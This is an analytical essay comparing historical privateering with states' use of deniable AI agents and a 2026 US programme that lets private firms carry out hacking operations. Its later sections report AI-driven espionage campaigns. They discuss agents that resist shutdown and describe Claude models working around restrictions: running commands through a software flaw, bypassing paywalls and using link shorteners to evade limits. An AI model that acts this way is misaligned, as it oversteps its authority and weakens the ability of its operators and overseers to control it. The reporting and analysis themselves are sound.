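Later governments that needed more ships had a better option than privateering. Prussia in 1870, and the United States and Spain in 1898, planned to put private vessels under naval command. A government that did this gained a merchant ship's speed and experienced crew, and could also send the ship to scout or carry troops, which no privateer would have done without pay. The government had to pay for this itself, but by the end of the nineteenth century the main naval powers had the money and officers they needed.

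The idea of cheap private force still has some supporters. During Donald Trump's second presidency, Lawfare reports, a bill in the US House of Representatives proposed letting the president commission privately armed groups to seize the members and property of drug cartels. Donald Trump Jr. had praised the idea as effective and efficient. Supporters liked its low cost to the government, as Americans had in 1812, even though the United States now has one of the most powerful navies in the world.

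## Indiscipline, quarrels with neutrals and earlier attempts at a ban

Privateers saved a government the cost of ships and wages, but they also attacked neutral merchants. Diplomats from neutral states had complained about this since the seventeenth century. Several governments proposed ending privateering between 1782 and 1823, but none of their proposals led to a general ban. The complaints were well founded, but they were also old, so something else must have changed by 1856.

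### Why privateers were hard to control

A naval captain was paid even if he captured nothing, but a privateer's owners recovered their costs only when a court condemned a prize. *A Challenge to State Authority* (Schnakenbourg, 2017) describes the conflict this caused in France. The king wanted privateers to attack every enemy they met, while the owners wanted profitable captures, whoever the victim was. Enemy and neutral ships used the same sea routes, and no official was there to see which ones a privateer stopped.

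Seizing a neutral ship with doubtful papers was a good gamble for a privateer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the cargo is worth £4,000 and the captain sees one chance in five that a court will find it to be enemy property. Bringing the ship in is then worth £800 to him on average. If the court releases the ship, he might owe its owner £1,000 in damages. But Stephen Lushington, the Admiralty judge whom Earl Grey consulted in 1856, recalled that owners received compensation in fewer than one such case in five hundred, so the risk of damages costs the captain less than £2 on average. He also loses some days of cruising and the men he puts aboard the prize, but this matters little if he has found no enemy ships for weeks.

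The temptation to seize neutral ships probably grew as a war went on. *The American Commissioners' Memorandum in Support of Article 23*, in the Papers of John Adams, explained in 1784 how privateering became unprofitable. At the start of a war, privateers surprised a few rich ships, which encouraged many more owners to fit out vessels. By then the enemy's merchant ships were armed and sailing in convoy, so more privateers were hunting fewer easy targets. The memorandum compared the business to a lottery in which a few won prizes and most investors lost. An owner facing a loss had good reason to turn to neutral ships, though the memorandum did not make this point.

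Peace left the crews without work. The memorandum claimed that privateersmen lost the habit of honest labour and added to the number of "Higwaymen & House-breakers". According to Crawford, American peace societies repeated the charge in petitions to Congress in 1819 and 1820. Both accusations came from opponents of privateering, who offered no figures. Events at sea give the charge better support. While Spain's American colonies fought for independence, privateering and piracy increased together, and American citizens illegally joined cruises that attacked the ships of countries at peace with the United States.

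Bonds and prize courts only partly corrected these incentives, because the governments that ran them wanted privateers at sea, and an injured neutral had to sue months later in the captor's own country. France, for instance, required privateers to deposit 15,000 livres from 1681. In 1694 the privateers of Dunkirk protested that the deposit was too high and that officials were harassing them. The navy minister needed them because France could no longer afford to fight with battle fleets, so he eased the rules, and privateering increased the next year.

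### How a capture became a dispute between governments

Because a privateer, unlike a pirate, carried his king's commission, his victims could demand compensation from the king. Schnakenbourg explains that the licensing state was supposed to punish a privateer who exceeded his orders, and that a neutral government could lawfully protest if it did not. England and the Dutch Republic wrote this duty into a commercial treaty in 1674, in which each promised to make its privateers compensate any subjects of the other whom they had harmed.

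In the summer of 1758 Denmark accused François Thurot, a privateer captain from Dunkirk, of entering the Norwegian port of Homborsund and plundering a ship from Flensburg. Norway and Flensburg both belonged to the Danish king, who was neutral. The evidence was clear, and the French government agreed to compensate the victims, though it had gained nothing from the attack. It planned to recover the money afterwards from Thurot, who was still abroad, by seizing what he earned from selling his prizes in Bergen.

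Other complaints ended less well for the neutral. In 1704 the French foreign minister told the Danish envoy that such attacks were very difficult to prevent. In 1761 the navy minister assured another Danish diplomat that any captain who seized an innocent ship would receive just punishment, but added that neutral merchants should take great care to leave no doubt about their trade. Ministers could give such answers for years because no one would start a war over one Danish ship. But each complaint reduced goodwill a little, and France needed neutral ships to carry naval supplies.

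France sometimes gave up a privateer's prize to keep a neutral state's goodwill. French prize judgments were subject to the king's council, and in 1704 the Admiral of France wrote that the king often ordered the judges to depart from the written rules for reasons of state. Two years later, France released the *Isle of Hanoe* at the request of the Swedish representative, although only the ship's flag was Swedish. A privateer who had correctly identified an enemy cargo could therefore lose it for diplomatic reasons, which discouraged the people the king relied on to fight.

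Even a state with hardly any navy could make Britain pay for seizing neutral cargoes, as Prussia showed by withholding a debt in 1752. British lenders had advanced money to Austria on the security of Silesia, and Prussia took over the debt when it seized the province. During the war that followed, British warships and privateers captured cargoes belonging to neutral Prussian merchants. Frederick II then stopped repaying the loan and demanded compensation. The British law officers answered that enemy goods on a friend's ship were lawful prize. Lord Colchester told the UK Parliament in 1856 that Montesquieu had thought this reply unanswerable, and that Prussia had in effect conceded the argument by paying the debt. He did not mention that Britain had paid £20,000 to close the Prussian claims in January 1756, when the two countries needed each other as allies.

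American merchants waited much longer for compensation for the losses they suffered from French warships and privateers in the 1790s, although the French government admitted that many of their claims were valid. As *Adams v. United States* recounts, French privateers went on taking ships while the two governments negotiated, and the settlement of 1800 cancelled the merchants' claims in return for France giving up its own national claims against the United States. The merchants argued that their government had traded away their claims and therefore owed them compensation. According to *Gray v. United States*, Congress passed three acts for their relief. President Polk vetoed the first, President Pierce, who defended privateering, vetoed the second, and President Arthur signed the third. By 1886, the Court of Claims noted, the dispute had lasted more than ninety years.

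### Baltimore's privateers and the Portuguese claims

The War of 1812 left American ports with fast ships and experienced crews. The new governments of Spanish America had enemies at sea but few sailors, so they issued privateering commissions, which Americans took up. The United States was neutral in these wars, but victims found that many of the ships that attacked them came from its harbours.

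Spain's consuls went to court over captured ships. *Plaintiffs v. Privateers* (Arlyck, 2012) begins with a letter of January 1817 in which Juan Stoughton, the consul in Boston, thanked his colleague in Baltimore for information about the *Mangore*, a private armed ship that had just reached the Chesapeake. Stoughton was suing over a Spanish merchant ship that had turned up in Massachusetts, which he believed the *Mangore* had captured. The same vessel seems to appear as the schooner *Mangoree* in a Supreme Court case reproduced by OpenJurist. The *Mangoree* had left Buenos Aires in January 1816 with a commission from the provisional government there, called at Port-au-Prince, and taken the Spanish brig *Divina Pastora* on 31 October. Its officers then moved the Spanish crew to the schooner and put their own men aboard the brig.

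Portugal had a harder problem. It was fighting José Artigas, who led a league of provinces around what is now Uruguay and also licensed privateers. In December 1818 the Portuguese consul in Baltimore wrote to the customs collector about one of them, the schooner *Alerta* (*Mr. Swift, Portuguese consul, to Mr. McCulloch, collector*). He wrote that the ship had received its commission at sea from an officer of another privateer, then come to Baltimore, refitted as a warship, and begun taking on a crew to attack Portuguese trade. Witnesses had already told a grand jury about it. He asked the collector to hold the ship until the president could decide what to do.

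The quarrel had by then reached both governments. The papers accompanying President Fillmore's *Message from the President of the United States* (1852) list the letters about Portuguese claims, starting with one of 20 December 1816 from the Portuguese minister, José Correia da Serra, to Secretary of State James Monroe. The two sides had exchanged seventeen letters by November 1819. John Quincy Adams, Monroe's successor, replied in March 1818 that the United States had done everything in its power to stop ships from arming in its ports and would not pay for captures outside its control. Portugal raised the matter again in 1849, and another fifteen letters followed. Its minister was still writing to Washington in February 1851, but Portugal never obtained compensation.

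A Portuguese merchant who lost a ship to the *Alerta* could see that Artigas had issued the commission, but Artigas led a rebellion and had no treasury that a foreign court could reach. The United States had a treasury but had not issued the commission. State liability for privateers worked tolerably well when the licensing government had trade and debts that an injured neutral could threaten, as Prussia had threatened Britain's lenders, but badly when captains could choose a government with nothing a neutral could threaten.

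Fillmore's papers also contain an American claim against Portugal. In September 1814 the *General Armstrong*, a New York privateer with a crew of ninety, stopped for water at Fayal in the Azores, which belonged to neutral Portugal. A British squadron attacked it at anchor. The governor reported that the British consul had counted 116 British killed and wounded, and that three people on shore were hurt. The Americans abandoned the ship and the British burned it. Its captain lodged a protest against the British commanders, and against Portugal for failing to defend its harbour. Although the privateer had done nothing wrong at Fayal, its visit drew a neutral island into the fighting and led to a dispute over the ship's loss that the American government was still pursuing with Portugal in 1851. This helps explain why, in 1854, Sweden and Denmark wanted to keep all privateers out of their ports.

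### Clarendon's comparison with pirates

Lord Clarendon used this history in the House of Lords on 22 May 1856, when he discussed the right Britain claimed to stop neutral ships. He said the commanders of British warships were men of honour who could answer for their conduct when they exercised this right, but that Britain also delegated it to privateers "whose only object is plunder". He said only the protection of a royal licence distinguished privateers from pirates, the common enemies of mankind.

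The charge was old. Schnakenbourg quotes Simon Linguet, a French writer at the time of the American Revolution, who called privateering thieving and said that a letter of marque might change its name "but not its nature". His contemporary Gabriel Bonnot de Mably thought it a remnant of barbarism that harmed those who practised it as well as their victims. Clarendon was repeating an accepted opinion in a speech defending an agreement he had signed. He gave no example of recent misconduct by a British privateer, and could hardly have done so, since Britain had licensed none in the war that had just ended.

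He also understated the importance of the licence, which for a foreign minister was the main difference between privateers and pirates. It allowed a Danish or American merchant to hold the British government responsible for what a privateer did, and it obliged that government to defend a captain its ministers had never met and could not dismiss until he came home. Clarendon received no claims for what pirates had done, so the licence added greatly to his office's work.

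### The treaty of 1785

Benjamin Franklin had wanted to end privateering since the War of Independence, although as American minister in France he had commissioned three privateers himself. According to Crawford, during the talks that ended the war the American negotiators proposed to Britain that neither country should license privateers against the other in future. They also wanted merchants and farmers to be left to work undisturbed in wartime. The final treaty contained neither provision.

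The Americans then offered the idea to the rest of Europe. On 10 November 1784 Franklin, John Adams and Thomas Jefferson sent Baron von Thulemeier, the Prussian envoy at The Hague, a draft commercial treaty that included the ban. In their covering letter, printed in the Papers of John Adams, they argued that the United States would give up more than it gained. Europe's rich trade with the West Indies had to pass close to American harbours, where privateers could easily attack it, while American ships carried mostly timber and provisions, which were worth little to an enemy. Thulemeier replied in December that pure zeal for humanity had inspired the article, and that he hoped every maritime power would adopt it.

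The *Treaty of Amity and Commerce with Prussia, 1785* promised in article 23 that if Prussia and the United States went to war with each other, merchant ships would "pass free and unmolested", and neither government would license private vessels to take them. This restrained both navies as well as privateers, but it applied only to a war between the two countries, which was unlikely. Both countries still expected to use privateers against everyone else, and other articles set rules for them. Under article 15, privateers that met a neutral ship of the other party had to stay out of cannon range and send no more than two or three men to examine its papers. Their commanders had to provide security before they received a commission, and were liable in person and property for any injury they caused. Under article 20, a citizen of either country who accepted an enemy's letter of marque against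 the other counted as a pirate.

Prussia was the only country that accepted article 23, in a treaty that ran for ten years. When the treaty came up for renewal in 1797, Secretary of State Timothy Pickering told John Quincy Adams, by then the minister in Berlin, to have the ban on privateers removed. Pickering reasoned that because the United States had a small navy and a large merchant fleet, privateers were its chief means of hurting an enemy at sea. The commissioners had offered to give up this same advantage in 1784. The new treaty of 1799 omitted the ban. According to an editors' note in a later printing of the *Treaty of Amity and Commerce*, the two countries afterwards revived only article 12 of the original, which protected enemy goods on neutral ships.

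Complaints about privateers had not weakened in those twelve years. French privateers were attacking American ships when Pickering sent his instruction. The attacks gave him no reason to have the United States give up privateers on its own, because a promise from Prussia would not have stopped the French.

### The proposals of 1792 and 1823

France's Legislative Assembly debated a ban on privateering in 1791 and 1792, and a few months before war broke out with Britain, the French ambassador in London proposed that both countries give it up. France also approached the United States. Jefferson replied from Philadelphia on 16 October 1792 as secretary of state, although Crawford says he received the proposal as ambassador in Paris. In the reply, printed in *The Writings of Thomas Jefferson*, he called the proposal benevolent and "worthy of the nation from which it comes". He said that the United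 States had already declared its views in a treaty the French letter mentioned, evidently the one with Prussia, and suggested that France might like some of that treaty's other principles too.

The plan ended when war with Britain broke out in 1793. Britain used its navy and privateers against French trade, and France did the same in return, calling its captures retaliation. An agreement with the distant and friendly United States could not have protected French merchants from the British. For a ban to work, the countries likely to fight each other had to agree to it before war began.

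John Quincy Adams made the most ambitious attempt at a ban. As secretary of state he had spent years answering Portuguese letters about privateers from Baltimore, and citizens of that city had asked Congress in 1820 to restrict them. In 1823 he proposed to Britain, France and Russia that they abolish "private war on the sea". He meant captures by warships as well as by privateers, because he thought a quarrel between states should not ruin individuals who took no part in it. He expected the proposal to interest Britain because it was at peace and privateers with Latin American commissions were attacking its trade.

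France and Russia were sympathetic but refused to accept the plan unless Britain did. France had already announced that it would license no privateers in its war with Spain that year. According to Crawford, the talks with Britain failed mainly for reasons that had little to do with captures at sea, so 1823 is an imperfect test of what the British thought of the plan. But Adams tried again as president, through his secretary of state Henry Clay, and Britain still opposed it. British officials had good reason to object, since Adams was asking the strongest navy in the world to stop capturing enemy merchant ships.

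Some American reformers had seen that privateering could be banned without also protecting merchants from warships. The Massachusetts Peace Society admitted in its 1820 petition that a consistent rule would do both, but it asked only for an end to privateering, which it considered the greater evil. Neither Adams nor President Pierce, in 1854, took this narrower approach.

| | 1785 | 1792 | 1823 | 1856 |
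|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the ban | United States, to Prussia | France, to Britain and the United States | United States, to Britain, France and Russia | France at the congress, with British encouragement |
| Would navies also have had to spare enemy merchantmen? | Yes | Not in the offer to London | Yes | No |
| Britain's answer | Had not accepted a similar clause in the peace talks | No agreement before war began | Opposed | Accepted |

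### Why the complaints do not explain the date

The arguments against privateers had been made by 1785. The American memorandum of that year called the practice "a remnant of the antient piracy", and Clarendon added little to it in 1856. By then, however, misconduct had declined. Europe's naval powers had fought no long war against each other since 1815, and as far as anyone has shown, no government issued letters of marque to American citizens in the Crimean War, although Russia tried to arrange it. Neutrals had far more to complain about in 1758 or 1797 than in 1856. If their complaints had been enough to bring about a ban, it would have come during or just after one of the earlier wars.

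By 1856 the complaints about privateers had changed less than the terms of the proposed ban. The plan of 1823 would have stopped the British navy from capturing enemy merchant ships, which was one of its main weapons. Article 1 of the Declaration let the navy continue, and in exchange other governments got rules on neutral goods that they wanted. Sparing the navy had not been enough in 1792, when a French offer would also have left it free to make such captures but war broke out before the offer was agreed. In 1856 Britain and France were allies at the end of a war that both had fought for two years without privateers. Britain also had a possible war with the United States in mind.

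The old complaints made the ban easy to defend at home. Colchester disliked almost everything about how ministers had made the Declaration, yet he told the Lords that there "could be no objection" to its first article. He asked only whether other nations would agree to it and whether the words were clear. The French text abolished *la course*, which one published work on maritime law had translated as "cruising", and a British admiral would not have wanted to give up cruising. Diplomats and clergymen had called privateers robbers for so many years that no peer who opposed the Declaration wanted to defend them. In Washington, William Marcy had more reason to defend privateers, but he too avoided praising their motives. He wrote in 1856 that if the hope of prize money made privateersmen greedy, it must do the same to the officers and crews of a regular navy.

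## Why states use deniable AI agents, and whether stronger state forces would replace them

Governments licensed privateers when they wanted more ships than they could pay for, and they put their names on every commission. Stronger navies could take over the privateers' work. Stronger cyber forces could replace deniable AI agents in the same way only if states use the agents mainly because they lack capacity of their own. Much of the evidence suggests that states also want concealment, so that no one can prove who ordered an attack.

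### What investigators have found

A deniable AI agent works with little human direction for a state that hides its link to the agent. This definition excludes targeting software that an army openly uses and the hacking tools of a criminal gang that works only for itself. An intelligence service may run a deniable agent directly or have a proxy run it, meaning a non-state group or firm that acts for the state.

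The clearest known case dates from September 2025, when the American AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude models for espionage. Two months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations around the world. By Anthropic's estimate, AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions.

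The evidence for what the AI did is better than the evidence for who was behind it. The hackers used accounts on Anthropic's service, so the company could see what they had asked the model to do. Anthropic expressed high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but outsiders have to trust its judgement because it did not publish the evidence that connected the accounts to the Chinese government.

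Later cases are less clear. In June 2026 researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code and the attackers' logs. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), the attackers used Claude Code and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek against government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan. They also attacked financial firms in Europe, Australia and Asia, and stole login details through a payment platform. The government targets suggest espionage and the payment platform suggests theft, so the attackers may have been working for a state, themselves or both.

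In September 2026 Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, calls the campaign "Russian-aligned". An Israeli firm cited by Tom's Hardware says that hackers with suspected links to China used an autonomous AI system against Taiwan's government. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* cites a report that another AI-driven attack, also by hackers with suspected links to China, reached classified systems at the CIA and FBI. In November Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack, using a system called exploit_agent, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

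The descriptions of the attackers differ in how much they say about a state's role.

| Targets | Description of the attackers | What the description says about a state |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations (disclosed November 2025) | Chinese state-sponsored group | A government backed them |
| Thai, Afghan and Taiwanese bodies, financial firms (found June 2026) | Chinese actors | Nothing beyond nationality |
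| More than 20 organisations (disclosed September 2026) | Russian-aligned | They served Russian interests, perhaps without orders |
| Taiwan's government | Suspected China-linked hackers | A possible tie of some kind |
| CIA and FBI systems | Suspected China-linked hackers | A possible tie of some kind |
| Victims of exploit_agent (disclosed November 2026) | Russian-speaking hackers | Nothing beyond language |

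Only the 2025 campaign clearly fits the definition, and only if Anthropic's attribution is right. The shortage of clear cases does not show that deniable agents are rare, because when a state hides its role successfully, the public sees an ordinary crime or nothing.

### Why a state would want an agent it can deny

AI agents reduce the number of skilled people an attack requires, so a government can attack more targets with the same staff, or begin launching attacks with a much smaller staff than its rivals have. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that both criminals and state-sponsored hackers increasingly use AI to automate attacks and carry out more of them.

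The saving may soon be much larger. According to estimates from early 2026, AI systems' cyber capabilities were doubling about every eight months. If that rate continues, agents that can work against well-defended networks for weeks or months without constant supervision might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. These dates are a rough guess because the tests behind the estimates may not resemble real operations.

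Agents also help a state stay hidden. Every task a person does for an operation can leave evidence of who employs him, so a government that fears discovery has a reason to give agents more of the work. Fewer people then know about the operation and could reveal it. The spread of the technology also makes denials more believable. Anthropic's September report described a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for breaking into software, and Otto writes that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had. When students can do such work, a sophisticated attack is no longer good evidence that a government was involved.

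Even a government that acts in secret might hold back from an attack that could start a war, because its denial might not be believed.

### What the licence did for a privateer

A privateer could not work in secret, because he needed his letter of marque to protect him from trial for piracy and to sell what he captured.

A privateer's licence protected him from being hanged as a pirate and allowed a court to award him the ships he captured. An AI agent needs neither benefit, because software can't be hanged and an intelligence service can read the files it copies from a foreign ministry without a court ruling on who owns them. The people who run the agent may be arrested if they travel, but a public licence would make this more likely by identifying them.

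A licence would burden the state by making it responsible for the agent's actions. France agreed to compensate the Danish victims of the privateer François Thurot because he had carried a French commission. If Thurot had instead sailed without papers, on secret orders from the French navy minister, Denmark would first have had to prove that the orders existed, and France could have condemned him as a pirate while keeping any advantage his attacks had brought. A privateer saved his government the cost of a warship but left it responsible for what he did, while a deniable agent can save a government money and also let it avoid responsibility.

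The difference also affects what a ban would require. To comply with article 1 of the Declaration of Paris, a government had to stop issuing letters of marque, which it had always issued openly. A government that already denies using AI agents could promise to give them up without changing anything it says or does.

### Why capable states still use proxies

Britain had little use for privateers by 1856 because its professional navy could do their work. If states used cyber proxies only to make up for weak forces, the states with the strongest forces should use them least. China fits this prediction poorly. Defense One (2025) reports that the Chinese government can compel private firms to hack for it. It also cites former FBI director Christopher Wray, who said that China's cyber forces would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by 50 to 1 even if all of that staff worked on China.

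Wray was comparing a whole country's hackers with the staff of one police agency, and his figure does not show that China has all the skills it wants. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), credits China's network of private suppliers with making it more agile than the United States. China may therefore use firms because they are good at the work, but a shortage of its own hackers is plainly not the reason.

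Russia has long enlisted or coerced private companies and groups to attack Western targets, according to Defense One's *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (2026). It does this even though it also has capable intelligence services. According to CSIS, some criminal groups receive money from governments, while others take orders from them or act under pressure. In North Korea, by contrast, the state's own hackers commit crimes to get around sanctions.

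Iran shows how useful such relationships are to a state that wants to avoid blame. CSIS describes recent attacks on American water facilities as "likely Iranian". *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, by the lawyers Cooper and Chertoff (2026), attributes a campaign against municipal water and waste plants to likely Iranian proxies. An American official who wants to respond has to decide whether the difference between Iran and its proxies matters.

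These cases show that a state can have strong forces of its own and still use proxies, but not how much each government values secrecy compared with skill or low cost. AI agents may shift the balance towards state forces. Criminal proxies are awkward partners because they steal for themselves, attract the police and sometimes choose targets their patrons would have avoided. An intelligence service with good AI agents of its own would need such proxies less.

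A stronger cyber service might therefore use fewer criminals but more deniable agents. The comparison with navies fails here because a warship that replaced a privateer flew its country's flag, so the state did openly, through its own officers, what it had previously licensed others to do. Cyber services usually work in secret, so more staff and better models increase the number of attacks they can carry out and deny.

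Weaker states are closer to the position of the United States in 1812, which used privateers because it had few warships. A government with few hackers could use AI agents for a similar reason. If it later built a large cyber force, it would no longer need agents to make up the shortage, but it would still have the same reason as China or Russia to hide what the agents did for it.

### The American memorandum of August 2026

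The United States has chosen to use private hackers openly. On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), that lets approved American companies break into foreign criminal groups' computer systems on the government's behalf. The memorandum's stated reason for involving companies is that the government has "underutilized" their abilities. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, says American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to such crime in 2025.

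The National Coordination Center, part of a federal task force on homeland security, runs the programme under two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security. A company must pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the departments. It can then gather threat information from other businesses and public agencies and use it to propose an operation. The company may act only after the directors have reviewed the proposal, coordinated with each other and given written approval.

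The companies may carry out surveillance, in which they enter a system without the owner's permission and try to collect information undetected. They may also carry out what the memorandum calls effects operations, which disrupt, damage or destroy systems or data. The directors may not approve any operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum does not specify whether a more senior official could approve such an operation.

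If a company discovers that it has gone beyond its approval, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop and tell the Center immediately. The departments may require a company to put up a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. They must review each company's place in the programme at least once a year.

The rules on targets deal directly with deniability. A company may act only against a foreign group that is neither an institutional part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials must assume a group meets this test unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A Russian gang that takes some orders from an intelligence service but otherwise steals for itself therefore appears to remain a lawful target. CSIS's statement that the memorandum forbids operations against state-associated groups is too broad.

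The assumption turns deniability against the government that relies on it. If Moscow insists that a gang's members are ordinary criminals, Washington can accept this claim and let an American company attack the gang's servers. But Moscow may see this as an attack on people who work for it. Criminal hackers in Russia are hard to separate from the government, as DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program*. CSIS warns that separating them could take officials months of intelligence work, and the chance to act may pass in that time. Its analysts recommend that the US government give companies a list of permitted targets instead.

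ComplexDiscovery explains that the memorandum created a process for approving operations but did not itself authorise any. The directors had until about 11 October to write the operating procedures. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was moving to appoint leaders for the programme but had not settled how to pay the companies or what protection to give them. The directors' first progress report is due in February 2027.

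### How the programme compares with privateering

The government has published the rules and accepted responsibility for approving each operation, so the programme resembles privateering more than it resembles deniable action.

| | Privateer | Company in the American programme | Deniable AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state admit the arrangement? | Yes, in a public commission | Yes, in a published memorandum | No |
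| Who chooses the targets? | The captain, within the terms of his commission | The company proposes them and officials decide | The state or its proxy, in secret |
| What does the operator earn? | A share of the prizes | Undecided in mid-October 2026 | Nothing, though a proxy that runs it may want payment |
| What does the operator lose by breaking the rules? | His bond, and perhaps the prize | Its contract, and its bond if the department required one | Nothing under any public rule |
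| Who can answer a foreign victim's complaint? | The government that issued the commission | The US government | No government that admits responsibility |

The programme only partly resembles privateering, because individual operations may stay secret. A privateer had to bring his prize before a court and publish his claim to it. A company that spies on a gang's server in Romania is supposed to remain undetected, and some of the programme's rules are in a classified annex. If the server belongs to an innocent Romanian business, the owner may learn that someone broke in but never that the American government approved it. Unlike a deniable agent's victim, he would know that the programme exists, but that might not be enough for him to make a claim.

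### Licensed privateers or supervised contractors

Devin Lynch, a former director for cyber policy at the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, argues in an essay for Aspen Digital that the administration has brought back the privateering model without asking Congress. He thinks the memorandum recreates the old licence, rules and bond by presidential order. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to grant letters of marque, and a bill by Representative David Schweikert to allow them in cyberspace has been in committee since August 2025.

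Lynch relies heavily on the bond. "Governments command their agents," he writes. "They bond their licensees." In 1776 the Continental Congress required bonds of $5,000 from the owners of smaller privateers and $10,000 from those of larger ones, and Congress required bonds again in 1812. An ordinary contractor's bond guarantees that the government gets the work it has paid for, but Lynch thinks the new bond serves the same purpose as the privateer's, which was to restrain someone who used force out of the government's sight.

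This is not strong evidence by itself. The memorandum allows but does not require the departments to demand a bond, and a company would follow the same approval procedure whether or not it paid one. A bond is also little indication of how closely officials watch the work.

The administration regards the companies as contractors that act under its direction, control and authority. This matters because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to enter a computer without permission, exempts lawfully authorised law-enforcement and intelligence activity. Cooper and Chertoff consider the programme closer to ordinary defence contracting than to earlier proposals to let companies strike back at hackers on their own. CSIS adds that private firms have long helped the government with offensive cyber operations under contract.

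Lynch acknowledges that the main difference in the administration's favour is that officials must approve the companies' operations one at a time, whereas a letter of marque let a captain hunt any ship that fell within its terms. The companies also "take no prizes". Someone at a company may still carry out the attack, but many contractors already did so before August. The founder of an American cybersecurity firm told Defense One that someone in the private sector, instead of a law-enforcement officer, would now push the button.

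Lynch has a better argument about supervision. An official approves an operation before it starts, but the operation may move faster than any official can follow. Under the memorandum, the company has to notice that it has hit the wrong computer, stop and report itself, and it has to recognise that its operation might kill someone. Governments also had trouble supervising privateers at sea. The administration's description will be fair if the operating procedures put officials with the power to halt an attack beside the companies' staff, but Lynch's will be closer to the truth if officials mainly read reports afterwards. AI agents would make supervision harder still, and Cooper and Chertoff warn that a company could be liable for the results if its agent bypassed its limits.

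A company that goes beyond what it was approved to do may lose its legal protection, as a privateer could. No court has directly decided whether the exemption in the computer crime law covers private firms working for the government. Cooper and Chertoff also cite a recent Supreme Court decision, *Fluor v. Hencely*, under which contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise. Foreign courts would not have to recognise either protection.

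The method of payment may matter more to this dispute than the bond. A company on a fixed fee would have no financial reason to attack a doubtful target once it had a contract. CSIS suggests a pilot project to seize criminals' cryptocurrency. Suppose a company received a tenth of whatever it seized. It would earn $1 million from a $10 million wallet, and nothing from shutting down a gang that threatened hospitals but kept its money elsewhere. It would also gain from treating a wallet of uncertain ownership as criminal property. Privateers had the same incentive to bring in a neutral ship with doubtful papers.

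Nineteenth-century governments drew a similar line. Britain distinguished Prussia's volunteer fleet of 1870 from privateers, who fought for their own profit, because the fleet was under naval discipline. By that test, paid contractors under close official command would not be privateers. The American companies meet the test less well than the Prussian volunteers did, since their staff remain private employees.

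In remarks quoted by Defense One, Jeff Gray, who leads incident-response training at the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote of the programme, "That's privateering." He conceded that a letter of marque would have to come from Congress, but still thinks the strategy is sound. He expects attacks to increase at first, and adversaries to gain more cover for their own operations over time. If he is right about the cover, an openly licensed programme could make other countries' deniable attacks harder to identify.

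The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *A Case for Cyber Privateering* calls the memorandum too cautious and argues that private "cyber corsairs" should retaliate against hostile actors and deter them. Erica Lonergan, who studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, asked in Cybersecurity Dive whether the programme could lead to private operations directly against other states. The present rules exclude government agencies as targets, but targeting groups that a government partly directs already comes close to targeting the government itself.

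Lynch would build up public forces instead. He supports a separate US Cyber Force, for which a CSIS commission published a detailed plan in June 2026. In the meantime, he argues, the government can expand its existing work with allies and companies, which has dismantled criminal networks such as Emotet, Hive and LockBit under court warrants. He wants only federal employees to carry out offensive operations. Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, likewise told Cybersecurity Dive that such work is "an essentially governmental function".

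The history of the American navy gives Lynch's proposal some support, because the United States had less use for privateers once it had a professional fleet. The memorandum presents companies as a way to add capacity, so a larger public force could take over their work. Building that force would take years, as it did for the navy, and criminals would go on robbing Americans in the meantime. A Cyber Force would also have the skills and secrecy to run AI agents whose attacks a president could deny ordering.

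## Whether loss of control and diplomatic cost would lead states to give up deniable AI agents

A government might also give up deniable AI agents because they cause it too much trouble. Privateers seized neutral ships, and the governments that had licensed them had to answer for it. That trouble alone did not end privateering, even though everyone knew which government to blame. The same motive would therefore be enough only if AI agents caused their sponsors more trouble than privateers did, or harmed them more directly.

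### Two ways of losing control

An agent can exceed its instructions while still working for its operator. Suppose an intelligence service sends an agent to copy papers from a foreign ministry, and the agent breaks into a hospital's network because it finds a route to the ministry through it. The service did not want this, but the agent is still carrying out its task and the service can still switch it off. A privateer who seized a neutral ship in the hope of a prize behaved similarly.

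The other failure is an agent that its operator can no longer stop, which keeps running after the order to shut down, probably on computers the operator does not control. The closest parallel at sea is a privateer who turned pirate, although he still needed a port where he could sell what he took.

There is now good evidence for the first failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what they could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. According to Fortune's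 *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

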